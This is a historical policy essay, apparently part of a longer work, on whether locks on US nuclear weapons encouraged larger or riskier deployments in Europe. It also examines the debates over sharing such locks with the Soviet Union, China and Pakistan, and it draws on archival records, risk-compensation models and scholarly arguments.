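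If the growth of the 1950s had continued at 500 a year, Europe would have had about 6,000 weapons by 1966, roughly 1,000 fewer than it did. The locks might explain that difference, but so might rising production. American factories built 535 nuclear weapons in fiscal year 1954 and 7,178 in fiscal year 1960, so extending the 1950s trend in a straight line probably underestimates how many weapons were on the way. Deliveries were also late. Eight and a half months into fiscal year 1961, the Atomic Energy Commission had finished only 49 percent of the weapons planned for that year. Gilpatric warned Kennedy that carrying out the dispersal plan inherited from Eisenhower would take until well into 1962.

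The end of the build-up is even harder to reconcile with the enabling claim. On 1 June 1965, the day after McNamara's speech in Paris, Johnson set the first fixed ceiling on nuclear weapons in Europe, judging that the level he had already authorised was enough for known needs. In the same directive he told the Pentagon to fit locks to weapons in continental Europe as soon as practicable, starting with those on quick reaction alert. Weapons he had already authorised kept arriving, and the total rose by about 1,000 over the next 16 months. But from late 1966 to 1971, as more weapons received locks, the total barely grew.

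### The fastest growth was not in the best-locked weapons

If confidence in the locks drove the build-up, the weapons with the best locks should have increased fastest in number. Those were the aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles, which were to get coded switches. Honest John, Nike Hercules, artillery shells and demolition charges had simpler protection.

Exact yearly counts by type are still secret, but the plans suggest that the less protected weapons grew rapidly in number. Only about an eighth of the warheads Kennedy released for allies in 1962 were for strike aircraft, and the rest were for battlefield and air-defence weapons. In July 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted to defer the build-up of 8-inch shells, Honest John, Nike Hercules and demolition charges, all of which had the simpler protection, until officials had studied how NATO would use them.

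This does not rule out an effect, because officials may have thought the simpler protection was good enough. But at least one weapon, the Davy Crockett, went to Europe with no lock. This very small missile, meant for front-line troops, reached West Germany in October 1961, and the White House's lock programme the following year included nothing specific for it.

Asia offers a comparison, because Kennedy's order of June 1962 to buy locks covered only weapons for NATO. The United States sent new types of weapons to Asia at about the same time as to Europe. Sergeant and the Davy Crockett reached South Korea in July 1963, and 155 mm shells arrived in October 1964, four months before they reached West Germany. The number of weapons based in the Pacific peaked in 1967. The comparison is imperfect because American forces would have used the weapons in Asia themselves, so there was no worry about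 allied pilots.

By 1968 the Pentagon was closing some storage sites in the Pacific and ordering locks for weapons at others, to make the weapons it had already deployed there less vulnerable.

### What officials said when they approved shipments

In 1962 the White House asked the Joint Chiefs to explain their plan for that year's deployments. They replied that in peacetime they sent weapons as soon as the weapons were available and a unit could use them. Some warheads for allies were in storage because the allied units had repeatedly fallen behind schedule. The Joint Chiefs did not cite a lack of locks as a reason for delay.

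Even after ordering locks, Kennedy did not approve every request for more weapons. On 6 June 1962, the day Kennedy ordered locks for NATO's weapons, Gilpatric sent him a plan to give American forces more weapons. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, reviewed the plan and urged quick action, but Bundy worried about making major new political commitments. On 26 December Kennedy rejected the plan and kept the previous year's limits, partly because a new request was due soon.

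Allied requests fared better because the United States had already made promises. In November 1963 the State Department accepted most of the proposed weapons for allied forces on the grounds that they fulfilled existing commitments. In March 1965 it tentatively agreed that the United States had in effect committed itself to supplying warheads for any nuclear-capable forces that allies had acquired, or had taken steps to acquire, to meet NATO's goals for 1966. In return, the Defense Department agreed to interpret those goals as strictly as possible.

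When Johnson approved the 1964 plan, he required the Pentagon to follow Kennedy's policy on locks. That policy was to fit locks as soon as possible, but it did not forbid shipments in the meantime.

Demolition charges are better evidence for the claim. Soldiers would have used these small nuclear mines to block an invasion, so some had to be placed close to the border. McNamara suspended further shipments to Europe on 24 May 1965 while officials studied the matter, but stopping the deliveries already under way took another five weeks. In December 1968 Nitze told Johnson that the Pentagon was considering a new charge with better command and control.

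In April 1970 Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard asked President Nixon to approve a programme to supply demolition charges for use by allied teams. This time every charge would be fitted with a combination lock before it was sent out. Packard acknowledged that such weapons could create pressure to use them too early. Plans therefore could not assume that the president would release them, and troops had to be able to evacuate any charges placed ahead of the main defensive position.

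Packard cited better control, including locks, to help justify a risky deployment that officials had held back for years. But the extra charges were to fit under the existing ceiling for Europe. In May, Nixon approved the year's general deployment plan and put off a decision on the extra charges.

### Berlin, flexible response and a German bomb

The Berlin crisis of 1961 gave the United States a reason to strengthen its forces in Europe, and it may help explain the continued deployments for American forces. It is a poor explanation for the release to allies the following April, because Kennedy kept the halt on allied shipments throughout the summer of 1961 and asked for a study of tighter control.

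Flexible response was the strategy of meeting an attack with no more force than necessary, so that NATO would not have to start with a large nuclear strike. In principle, this should have reduced the need for tactical nuclear weapons. The State Department wanted to use them only if NATO was being overwhelmed or could not otherwise regain a vital objective. In a draft memorandum of October 1964, McNamara set out three limited ways to use nuclear weapons, from a demonstration in one area to a battle lasting less than a few weeks. He also argued that the United States already had more weapons in Europe than it could use.

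The Joint Chiefs drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that flexible response, which NATO formally adopted in January 1968, required the weapons already planned. Since officials used the same strategy to argue both for and against more weapons, the strategy alone does not explain the build-up.

American leaders also wanted to keep West Germany from getting its own bomb. Johnson's guidelines for talks with NATO in December 1964 included preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing the Germans' ability to take separate nuclear action. Nuclear sharing gave West Germany a role in nuclear defence without a national arsenal. That was a reason to put American bombs on German aircraft, but doing so created the danger that a pilot or commander would use one without permission. A lock reduced that danger. If it made officials more willing to use sharing to discourage a German bomb, it permitted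 deployment, as the enabling claim holds. But the United States had put the bombs on alert before it had locks, so the motive was strong enough without them.

### The Jupiters in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no locks. Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union might attack them in response to American action against Cuba, and that their crews might then fire without waiting for his approval. He had to rely on an order to American troops to destroy the missiles rather than allow an unauthorised launch.

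He did not restrict every unlocked weapon, since during the same crisis he relaxed the limits on what NATO's alert aircraft could carry.

To help settle the crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey. They were gone by the end of April 1963, and the United States also removed the Jupiters from Italy.

The Jupiters were to be the first weapons fitted with locks, but the United States withdrew them before that work was due to finish in June 1963. Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean took over their role, much as the congressional subcommittee had suggested in 1961. The prospect of better control did not persuade Kennedy to keep the exposed Jupiters when he had a safer replacement and a diplomatic reason to remove them.

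### What would probably have happened without locks

Kennedy would probably have sent most of the weapons even without the locks, since he had promises to keep and released about 1,000 warheads before their locks were ready. He also had other ways to reduce the risk, such as better guards and limits on which weapons allied aircraft could carry.

It is harder to judge what would have happened if no locks had been planned. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy let the 1962 shipments go ahead knowing that locks would follow. Otherwise it might have opposed the shipments more strongly, especially those of bombs for allied aircraft. The United States might also have withdrawn many weapons if an allied unit had tried to seize one. The locks may therefore have made the deployment easier to sustain, even if they had little effect on its size.

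### Sharing and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, was another threat to nuclear sharing. It forbids states with nuclear weapons to transfer them, or control over them, to anyone else. The United States argued that sharing was compatible with the treaty because Americans kept custody and control in peacetime. They would hand over the weapons only after a decision to go to war, and the United States held that the treaty would no longer apply at that point. American officials explained this position to their allies in 1967 and informed the Soviet Union, which did not object at the time.

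Locks made part of that argument more convincing. It was harder to claim that Americans had custody of an American bomb once it was on a German aircraft, but a pilot who lacked the code did not control its use.

Soviet leaders, however, were more concerned about who would own the weapons and have a say in their use. They strongly opposed the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. Some proposals for a shared NATO force would have weakened American control. *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes a 1963 scheme by the strategist Klaus Knorr in which five members would decide by majority vote in wartime, so three countries without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the United States and Britain.

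The Soviet Union opposed the American plan for the Multilateral Force, even though it kept a US veto, because it would have made West Germany a part-owner of nuclear missiles. NATO never agreed on how to command the fleet. Instead, it created a planning group where allies could discuss nuclear policy without jointly owning more weapons (Bell 2024, *Modernise, Expand or Complement?*).

Dropping the fleet removed the main Soviet objection and made it easier for Moscow to tolerate the existing arrangements. The locks may have made American assurances more believable, but there is little sign that they were decisive. If they helped nuclear sharing survive the treaty, they also helped keep the weapons in Europe.

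### Verdicts on the three versions

The evidence that the locks led to more weapons in Europe is weak. Plans for locks may have eased the April 1962 release, and they probably made later shipments to allies less controversial. But most of the growth has other explanations, mainly earlier promises to allies and a large production backlog. Johnson also capped the total while the locks were still being installed.

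Even if the locks had caused the whole doubling in weapons, the total risk of unauthorised use would still have fallen if the locks cut the risk per weapon by more than half. But the expected number of accidents would have roughly doubled.

The claim that locks led to deployments in riskier places or at higher readiness is no better as a general account of the decade. Allied aircraft were already on alert, the Davy Crockett went to Germany without a lock, and the Jupiters left before their locks were due to be finished. The clearest exception is Packard's proposal for demolition charges, in which he used locks as part of the case for a dangerous deployment near the border. But Nixon had not yet agreed to send the charges, so the proposal shows only that officials used this argument.

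A proposal to cut the European stockpile directly tests the "longer stays" version. In January 1968 Nitze, by then deputy defence secretary, stopped further increases and asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a small reduction. In April he asked them to set priorities for reducing the total. The Pentagon's systems analysts thought even 7,161 weapons were more than NATO needed. In June the Joint Chiefs opposed any cut, arguing that NATO's strategy required the planned deployments. They did not argue that locks had made the weapons safe enough to stay. In August Nitze settled for holding the total at its January level.

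## 1962 to 2007: Whether to give the locks to rivals and new nuclear states

Officials seldom asked whether locks on American weapons would encourage deployment. They and their academic advisers discussed the question much more directly when the locks would go to another country. *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), written by four American military officers at Harvard, proposed helping new nuclear states keep their weapons safe and secure. It warned that greater confidence in security might increase "a state's willingness to accept the risks, now reduced, of greater readiness".

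That is the enabling claim applied to another country's arsenal. The officers still favoured helping because an accidental detonation could kill millions of people and a nuclear-armed neighbour might mistake it for an attack.

By then the United States had already faced the choice several times. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) uses archives and 20 interviews to compare American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology. The United States described its locks to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but withheld them from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after 1998. Ding attributes the difference partly to the locks' growing complexity. A speech could convey the idea of the early locks, but sharing the later ones required close work between scientists who trusted each other.

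### Telling the Soviet Union

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union did not order a full alert of its missile forces. Frketic and colleagues quote a 1987 article by the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who wrote that the Kennedy administration thought one reason was that Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their own command and control.

If that was right, sharing the locks could make a Soviet officer less able to launch a weapon without orders, but it could also give Moscow less reason to hold back from a full alert in the next crisis.

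The administration decided to share the idea with the Soviet Union. On 19 December 1962 John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistants, described the American locks in general terms at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan, intending the Soviets to hear about them. The following year, with the administration's approval, American scientists explained the locks to Soviet scientists in Dubrovnik at one of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met privately to discuss nuclear dangers. Caldwell inferred that officials thought central civilian control over Soviet weapons was good for both countries.

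American officials later considered going further. In 1965 a government committee led by Roswell Gilpatric recommended that the United States consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices and with something else that censors have deleted. A member told Caldwell that the committee had discussed the locks. American negotiators were also prepared to tell the Soviets more during talks on preventing nuclear accidents, but the Soviets showed no interest. Frketic and colleagues cite strong evidence that the United States demonstrated its locks to the British, who decided not to adopt them. Britain still kept its nuclear forces, so at least one government was comfortable deploying nuclear weapons without the locks.

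The Soviet Union eventually fitted locks. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes that early Soviet weapons had no blocking devices and that these came "much later". Until then, units checked the codes in an order against codes they had received in advance, which could expose a false order but could not physically stop a crew from firing. According to Ding, the Soviet locks were in place by the end of the 1960s. In the 1980s the commander of the Soviet missile forces acknowledged that the Soviets had received the early American information, although they might have developed locks without it.

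Soviet missiles became much readier to fire in the later 1960s, at about the time the locks arrived. But the Soviet Union was also replacing missiles that crews had to fuel before launch with missiles that could be kept fuelled in underground silos. That would have made a higher alert level possible with or without locks.

### China's request

Scientific contacts between the United States and China resumed after the political opening of the early 1970s. Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that contacts on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon followed, and that China was eager to learn.

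China's leaders had reasons to worry about control of their weapons. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. According to Frketic and colleagues, Defence Minister Lin Biao tried to overthrow Mao Zedong in 1971, and the failed coup reportedly made Chinese leaders think about civilian control over the military.

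When China asked for American help with locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared the technology would reveal too much about American warheads. Relations between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was less of an obstacle with China than it would be with Pakistan, because it recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state. Its ban on helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons therefore did not apply. The refusal suggests that secrecy alone could be enough to stop a transfer. Officials may also have worried about Chinese deployments, but the refusal does not show that they did. Arceneaux puts China among the states that keep tight central control until late in a crisis, often by storing warheads apart from their missiles. A lock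 could have made it safer for China to store them together.

### Pakistan after the 1998 tests

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and its army seized power in October 1999. The United States debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, right after the tests and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many nuclear experts in the American government favoured offering the locks, because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists.

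The outcome became public in November 2007, when David Sanger and William Broad reported it in the New York Times. Lewis (2007), a nuclear weapons specialist, wrote in the blog post *No PALs For Paks* that the report showed definitively that the United States had not shared the locks. Columbia Journalism Review (2007) criticised the newspaper for withholding what it knew for three years.

Sanger and Broad gave three reasons for the decision:

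- Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law.
- Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons.
- Pakistan suspected that American parts could contain a secret "kill switch" with which the United States could turn off its warheads.

Pakistan's suspicion was reasonable, since the United States had built the locks to keep its own allies from firing without its consent. Pakistan could choose its own codes, but it would have had trouble proving that nobody in Washington had another way to block the weapon. Frketic and colleagues had predicted in 1996 that a country that was offered such help might suspect the United States of wanting the power to block its weapons.

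The legal question was less clear. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any other state manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, or "control over such weapons". The United States had joined the treaty. Pakistan had not, and it does not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it had not tested a weapon before 1967. Frketic and colleagues argued that the ban covers control that makes a weapon easier to use, not control that prevents its use. They also thought a state that already had weapons would not be acquiring anything. Stephen Miller, a Harvard scholar they quote, thought instead that sharing information or technology about nuclear weapons with such a state would breach the treaty even if the only motive was safety.

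The officers' legal distinction is persuasive if a lock only prevents use. It is harder to maintain if, as the enabling claim holds, the lock also makes a government willing to assemble its weapons and place them on missiles, because the weapons are then easier to use on command.

The United States instead gave Pakistan training and equipment, which *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* values at about $100 million, roughly one percent of all American aid to Pakistan over the same period. Help with guarding stored weapons is less likely to encourage deployment than a lock is, because such help loses much of its benefit when the weapons leave storage.

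### Safer in pieces

Some Americans also feared that giving Pakistan locks would encourage it to keep assembled weapons ready for use, an objection missing from the newspaper's list of reasons. Kerr and Nikitin (2007) reported to the US Congress in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* that Pakistan then had about 60 warheads and apparently stored them unassembled, with the nuclear core separate from the conventional explosives and both separate from the missiles and aircraft.

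Feaver argued that a new nuclear state is safer keeping its weapons disassembled than keeping them assembled and locked. If the core is in another building, a fire can't set off a nuclear explosion, and a rebellious officer has to seize several sites instead of one. A lock might slow the officer down, but it wouldn't stop a fire from setting off an explosion. An American offer of locks could therefore make the weapons less safe if it persuaded the government to replace the simple safeguard of separate storage with a more sophisticated but weaker one.

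Scott Sagan had a similar worry. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz 2003), a published debate, he wrote that safety problems would "largely remain dormant" while new nuclear states did not deploy fully assembled weapons. He thought the United States should in principle share its technology and experience with these states, but doubted that this would work, because safer weapons could lead their armed forces to run large arsenals on high alert.

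Kenneth Waltz expected new nuclear states to look after their weapons because they had "every incentive to do so". On this view, a government given locks would not cancel out their benefit by taking foolish risks. Sagan replied that armed forces do not always act in the national interest. An officer may care more about readiness or the size of the force than about a small chance of disaster, and subordinates who expect blame have a reason to hide near-accidents.

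### Attack, condemn or assist

Feaver had already examined the choice more formally with the political scientist Emerson Niou in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996). They began by noting that the existing US policy of denying materials and help to countries that want nuclear weapons makes those that build them anyway more likely to end up with unsafe arsenals.

Their models have two players, the United States and a country developing nuclear weapons. The United States can keep opposing the programme in the hope that the country gives it up, attack the programme, or accept the weapons and help make them safe. The best choice depends on three things:

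1. **American preferences.** A "purist" United States puts stopping the spread of weapons first, while a "pragmatist" is more willing to accept that it has failed.
2. **The other country.** It can be large or small, friendly or hostile, and more or less willing to take risks.
3. **How far the programme has got.** The country may not yet have a weapon, may have one it has not deployed, may be starting to deploy, or may have finished.

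Feaver and Niou gave special attention to a small enemy such as North Korea, which they treated as a signalling game, in which each side is unsure what kind of opponent it faces and draws conclusions from the opponent's moves. Such a game can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies that neither side would abandon on its own. Each side tries to push the game towards the equilibrium it prefers. North Korea wants one in which the United States never attacks, whether the United States is purist or pragmatist, while the United States wants one in which North Korea never deploys, whatever kind of country it is.

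The stage of a country's nuclear programme matters most in deciding whether to offer it locks. Locks can make weapons safer with little risk of causing their deployment if the country has already finished deploying them. If the weapons are still in storage, as Pakistan's were, the offer may influence whether the country deploys them. A promise of future help could also weaken a threat to attack, because it would suggest that the United States was ready to accept the weapons.

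The model clarifies the choice but is not enough to settle it, because an American president using it would still need to estimate how much the other government's plans depended on getting locks.

### Assembly in a crisis

Feaver's objection assumes that the weapons will stay disassembled if the United States refuses to help. The main reply is that a frightened government will assemble them in a crisis anyway, and they will then have no locks.

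Arceneaux describes a command system called "conditional control", in which leaders keep the parts of their weapons separate but close together in peacetime. Early in a crisis, they quickly assemble the weapons and give lower-level commanders the ability to use them. Pakistan borders India, its expected enemy, so it might have only minutes to respond to an attack. Sagan thought such short warning would make accidents more likely than they had been early in the Cold War, when the superpowers had hours to check a warning.

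Before the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein authorised senior commanders to fire missiles with biological and chemical warheads at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had struck Baghdad. During the war, an American air strike on an ammunition bunker caused an explosion so large that Soviet and Israeli officials contacted Washington about it. An Iraqi commander who had lost contact with the capital might have mistaken a similar blast for a nuclear strike.

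However, the reply exposes a weakness in the case for locks. Under conditional control, leaders remove the technical barriers to use at about the same time as they assemble the weapons. Narang sees the timing of that step as the central choice in designing a command system. A lock therefore helps only if leaders assemble a weapon but still withhold the code.

Soldiers may also bypass the controls themselves. According to Sagan, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis so they could launch them independently. When investigators arrived, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

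So locks would help a state that was certain to assemble its weapons in a crisis but would keep the codes at headquarters for some time. They could do harm in a state that would otherwise keep its weapons disassembled for all but a few days.

### What Pakistan built without American locks

By 2023 Pakistan had about 170 warheads, according to an estimate by Hans Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists. That was nearly three times the number that Kerr and Nikitin had reported in 2007. In April 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that it intends for nuclear use against an Indian ground attack. Because the range is so short, a commander who expected to need the missile would have to move it forward early.

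Pakistan's arsenal grew larger and more exposed without American locks, so refusing to share them was not enough to prevent that growth. Pakistan built up the arsenal mainly because it feared India's stronger conventional forces, much as the United States had put nuclear weapons in Europe because it feared the Soviet army.

But Pakistani officials say the country developed its own coded controls, so Pakistan is an imperfect test of what happens without locks. Those controls may have given the government some of the confidence that critics feared American locks would provide. Outside analysts generally think Pakistan still keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. If so, its own controls have not led it to keep assembled weapons on constant alert, the outcome that worried Feaver.

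### Seat belts and risk compensation

The best-known evidence that people offset safety gains by taking more risk comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the safety equipment that the US government began requiring in new cars in the 1960s, including seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the equipment.

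Peltzman argued that these studies ignored how drivers would respond. Driving fast has benefits, such as a shorter journey, but it raises the risk of injury. If a seat belt makes each crash less harmful, the driver has less reason to go slowly and may speed up. Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and compared this with the number who did die. He concluded that riskier driving had cancelled virtually the whole gain from the rules. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

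Later research has generally not found such a complete offset. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that introduced seat belt laws at different times. If belts made people drive more dangerously, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen as more drivers wore them. Cohen and Einav found no significant rise in those deaths, and found that greater belt use reduced deaths overall.

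Some compensation for nuclear locks is therefore plausible, but it would not necessarily cancel the benefit. Governments may be more prone to it than drivers, because officials explicitly discuss safeguards when they decide where to put weapons. But a government's wish for weapons depends heavily on its enemies and allies, which a lock does not change.

People who live near a base or in a neighbouring country are in the same position as Peltzman's pedestrians. They bear much of the risk from a larger deployment but may have no say in it. A government can therefore accept a trade-off that looks good to it but bad to them.

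### When do more weapons cancel the gain?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how compensation could outweigh a good lock. Suppose that a country has 3,500 weapons. Each year, each weapon has a one in a million chance of detonating through unauthorised use and another one in a million chance of detonating by accident. The expected number of detonations per year is

3,500 × (0.000001 + 0.000001) = 0.0070

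or about one every 143 years. Locks then cut the risk of unauthorised use to a fifth of its former level, and the government doubles the number of weapons:

7,000 × (0.0000002 + 0.000001) = 0.0084

The annual risk of unauthorised use falls from 0.0035 to 0.0014, but the annual risk of an accident doubles from 0.0035 to 0.0070. The combined risk rises by a fifth, to about one accident or unauthorised use every 119 years, even though the locks work well and each weapon is safer than before.

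To find the break-even point, let N be the original number of weapons, u the yearly risk of unauthorised use per weapon, and a the yearly risk of an accident. The locks divide u by k, and the government multiplies the number of weapons by m. The total risk falls only if

mN(u/k + a) < N(u + a)

which means that

m < (u + a) / (u/k + a)

In the example the limit is 2/1.2, or about 1.67, so the government could increase its arsenal to about 5,800 weapons before the extra accidents cancelled the gain. Even a perfect lock would only allow it to double the arsenal, because the lock does not reduce the accident risk.

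The limit depends heavily on which danger was greater to begin with.

| Accident risk compared with risk of unauthorised use | Break-even growth if locks cut unauthorised use fivefold | Break-even growth with a perfect lock |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 3.67 times | 11 times |
| Equal | 1.67 times | 2 times |
| Ten times as large | 1.08 times | 1.1 times |

These figures treat all detonations as equally bad. An unauthorised attack on an enemy city would probably do more harm than an accident at a remote base, and would be more likely to start a war. If we count the attack as ten times worse than the accident, the case with equal risks has the same break-even points as the top row, and doubling the arsenal would still leave the country better off.

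Feaver's objection concerns how long the weapons are assembled, not how many there are, so it needs a slightly different calculation. Suppose a weapon in pieces has a total yearly risk of 0.1 in a million. Using the earlier figures, an assembled weapon has a risk of 2 in a million without a lock and 1.2 in a million with one. If the state would assemble its weapons for only one month a year, the average risk is about 0.26 in a million without locks and about 0.19 with them. But if the state keeps its weapons assembled all year because they have locks, the risk rises to 1.2 in a million, more than four times what it was without locks.

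With these numbers, locks that led to permanent assembly would reduce the risk only if the weapons would otherwise have been assembled for at least 58 percent of the year. The true threshold could be lower, because a month of crisis is more dangerous than a month of peace and the lock may provide most of its benefit during crises.

Nobody knows the inputs well enough to apply these formulas to a real arsenal. The official limits on accident risk are design targets, not measured rates, and figures for unauthorised use are even harder to find. Nobody knows how much a lock reduces the risk of unauthorised use either, since an insider may already have the code.

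No nuclear weapon is known to have produced a nuclear explosion by accident or without authorization. That record is reassuring, but it gives only a rough upper limit on the risk. If 3,500 weapons went 30 years without such an explosion, and the risks were independent and constant, the record would rule out only a yearly risk above about 29 in a million per weapon, with 95 percent confidence. Yearly risks of one in a million and 20 in a million would both be consistent with it.

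The growth factor is just as uncertain, since it should count only the weapons that a state added because of the locks. Estimating it for Pakistan would require knowing how many weapons the country would have built, and how many it would have kept assembled, if the United States had agreed to share the locks.

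## Since 1974: Withdrawals, underground vaults and renewed interest in nuclear sharing

The United States began cutting its nuclear weapons in Europe in the mid-1970s, partly because officials feared that someone would seize them. By then it had been fitting locks for more than a decade. In this case, locks did not reliably lead the government to leave weapons in place, which counts against the "longer stays" version of the enabling claim.

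### War between two hosts

On 15 July 1974, Greek officers on Cyprus overthrew the island's president on orders from the military government in Athens. Turkey invaded five days later. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO and had aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked an aide, Thomas Reed, whether he could reach the American officers who held the keys.

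In a later account quoted by Kristensen, Reed said the Americans were still in charge, but at one air base "things got a little dicier". The host country's soldiers wanted to get in, and its airmen wanted to keep them out. Crews hurried the bombs from the alert aircraft back to their bunkers while the opposing commanders talked under a white flag.

The Department of Defense's official history, *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, records an order that Schlesinger gave when Turkish troops landed on Cyprus. Censors have deleted the order's central words, but it concerned aircraft in Greece and Turkey and anti-aircraft missiles in Greece. According to Kristensen, the United States took its bombs off Greek and Turkish alert aircraft and moved the warheads of Greek Nike Hercules missiles from the field into storage, which is probably what Schlesinger had ordered.

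Schlesinger learned at the time that many of the weapons still had no locks, so the crisis does not show how officials would have behaved if all of them had. But locks would not have ended the stand-off at the fence, because soldiers who seized a locked bomb could still have bargained with it, and its rightful guards would have had to take it back by force.

The Ford administration considered removing the weapons from Greece altogether, but kept them there after the State Department warned that removal would further alienate the Greek government, which had just withdrawn its forces from NATO's military command. Kristensen writes that Greece left the command because it thought removing the bombs from its aircraft favoured Turkey. The official history instead cites NATO's failure to stop the Turkish invasion, which was probably the more important reason.

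By August 1975 Congress had stopped military aid to Turkey because of the invasion, and the Turkish government was closing American installations. That month Schlesinger discussed the nuclear weapons at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, with President Ford and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to a record published by the National Security Archive (2019), Schlesinger proposed telling the Turks that there had been some "mistake" and then removing the weapons.

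Brown said that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the storage sites. Under the existing instructions, an American officer who lost contact with the outside could decide for himself to start shooting. Brown wanted to change this except for an obvious raid. Fifteen years after Harold Agnew advised a sentry in Germany to shoot at the bombs, protecting the weapons could still depend on one American's decision to open fire. Turkey made no move against the weapons, and they stayed.

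### How much of the decline came from doubts about control

The cuts had other causes besides Cyprus. Congress had been debating the European stockpile, and Pentagon reviews in 1973 and 1974 concluded that it was too large. In the Pacific, the Joint Chiefs had become concerned about the security of storage sites as more weapons arrived, and a Pentagon inspector reported in September 1974 that the number ashore was "well in excess" of requirements. The concerns about security and surplus reinforced each other, because a surplus weapon posed a risk without any military benefit.

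The table gives Kristensen's totals up to 2007 and a current estimate.

| Date | US nuclear weapons in Europe | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 7,300 | The peak |
| 1980 | About 5,800 | Surplus weapons, fears about security, retirement of older types |
| 1985 | Nearly 6,000 | New cruise and ballistic missiles |
| May 1990 | Nearly 4,000 | A NATO decision of 1983 and a US-Soviet missile treaty |
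| 1992 | 700 | The end of the Cold War |
| 1994 | 480 | Completion of the same cuts |
| 2007 | About 350 | Greece's exit from the nuclear mission, changes at German bases |
| 2026 | About 100 | Withdrawal from Britain, smaller stocks elsewhere |

The number of US nuclear weapons in Europe fell by about 1,500 between 1971 and 1980, roughly a fifth of the total decline since the peak. Doubts about control therefore explain at most that share of the decline, and probably much less, because the surplus of weapons would have justified some of those cuts anyway. The United States also responded to the doubts by improving control. By the end of 1976 it had fitted locks to all its tactical nuclear weapons, and most of those in Europe stayed there.

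Politics and treaties account for most of the rest. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 new American missiles and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The plan caused large public protests. In October 1983 NATO ministers meeting at Montebello, Canada, agreed to withdraw 1,400 older warheads, plus one more for every new missile warhead that arrived. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the new American ones.

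On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of all ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapons from overseas. That left about 1,400 air-delivered bombs in seven European countries, and NATO soon decided to halve that number. Doubts about the control of Soviet weapons, rather than American ones, had some influence on Bush's decision. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, he hoped the Soviet leaders would pull back their own weapons.

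These withdrawals were the fastest of the whole period, even though every American tactical weapon had a lock by then. The locks did not keep the weapons in Europe once the Soviet threat had faded.

Poor control did not lead to withdrawals either. In 1993 the US Air Force inspected 12 nuclear units in Europe and rated five unsatisfactory, mainly because their staff were inexperienced and badly trained. Kristensen calls this an unintended effect of the cuts, since fewer nuclear posts meant fewer people with nuclear experience. The Air Force responded with more training and inspections. President Clinton reauthorised the deployment of the 480 bombs in November 2000.

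Individual bases lost their weapons mostly for local reasons. Greece left the nuclear mission in 2001, and the United States took back 20 bombs. It withdrew another 20 in 2003, when Germany closed its base at Memmingen. Kristensen attributes the slow decline after 1994 mainly to such closures.

### Vaults under the aircraft

The fears of the 1970s also led to a new way of storing the bombs. Until then, a base kept most of its bombs in bunkers behind a double fence. Moving them to the aircraft took hours and a large crew, and in a crisis Soviet intelligence might have noticed the move and taken it for preparation for an attack. Keeping bombs loaded on alert aircraft avoided the delay, but the aircraft were not designed as secure storage.

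In 1976 the Sandia weapons laboratory began studying how to safeguard nuclear weapons overseas, and by 1979 it had worked out how to spread them among the aircraft shelters. This led to the Weapons Storage and Security System, which stores the bombs in underground vaults. Each vault is a steel structure set in reinforced concrete under the floor of a hardened shelter, directly beneath the aircraft. An elevator raises a rack that can hold four bombs. When the rack is down, a heavy lid covers it, and sensors in the concrete detect attempts to break in. A few people can load an aircraft within minutes.

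The vaults came close to increasing both safety and readiness, which the Joint Chiefs had argued in 1961 that no single device could do. The Air Force said that they improved "survivability, safety, security, and operational availability" and made the bombs less conspicuous to foreign intelligence. An enemy would have to attack many shelters instead of one storage area. An aircraft could stand without bombs loaded and still be nearly ready, which reduced the chances of an accident with a loaded aircraft and of a pilot taking off with a bomb.

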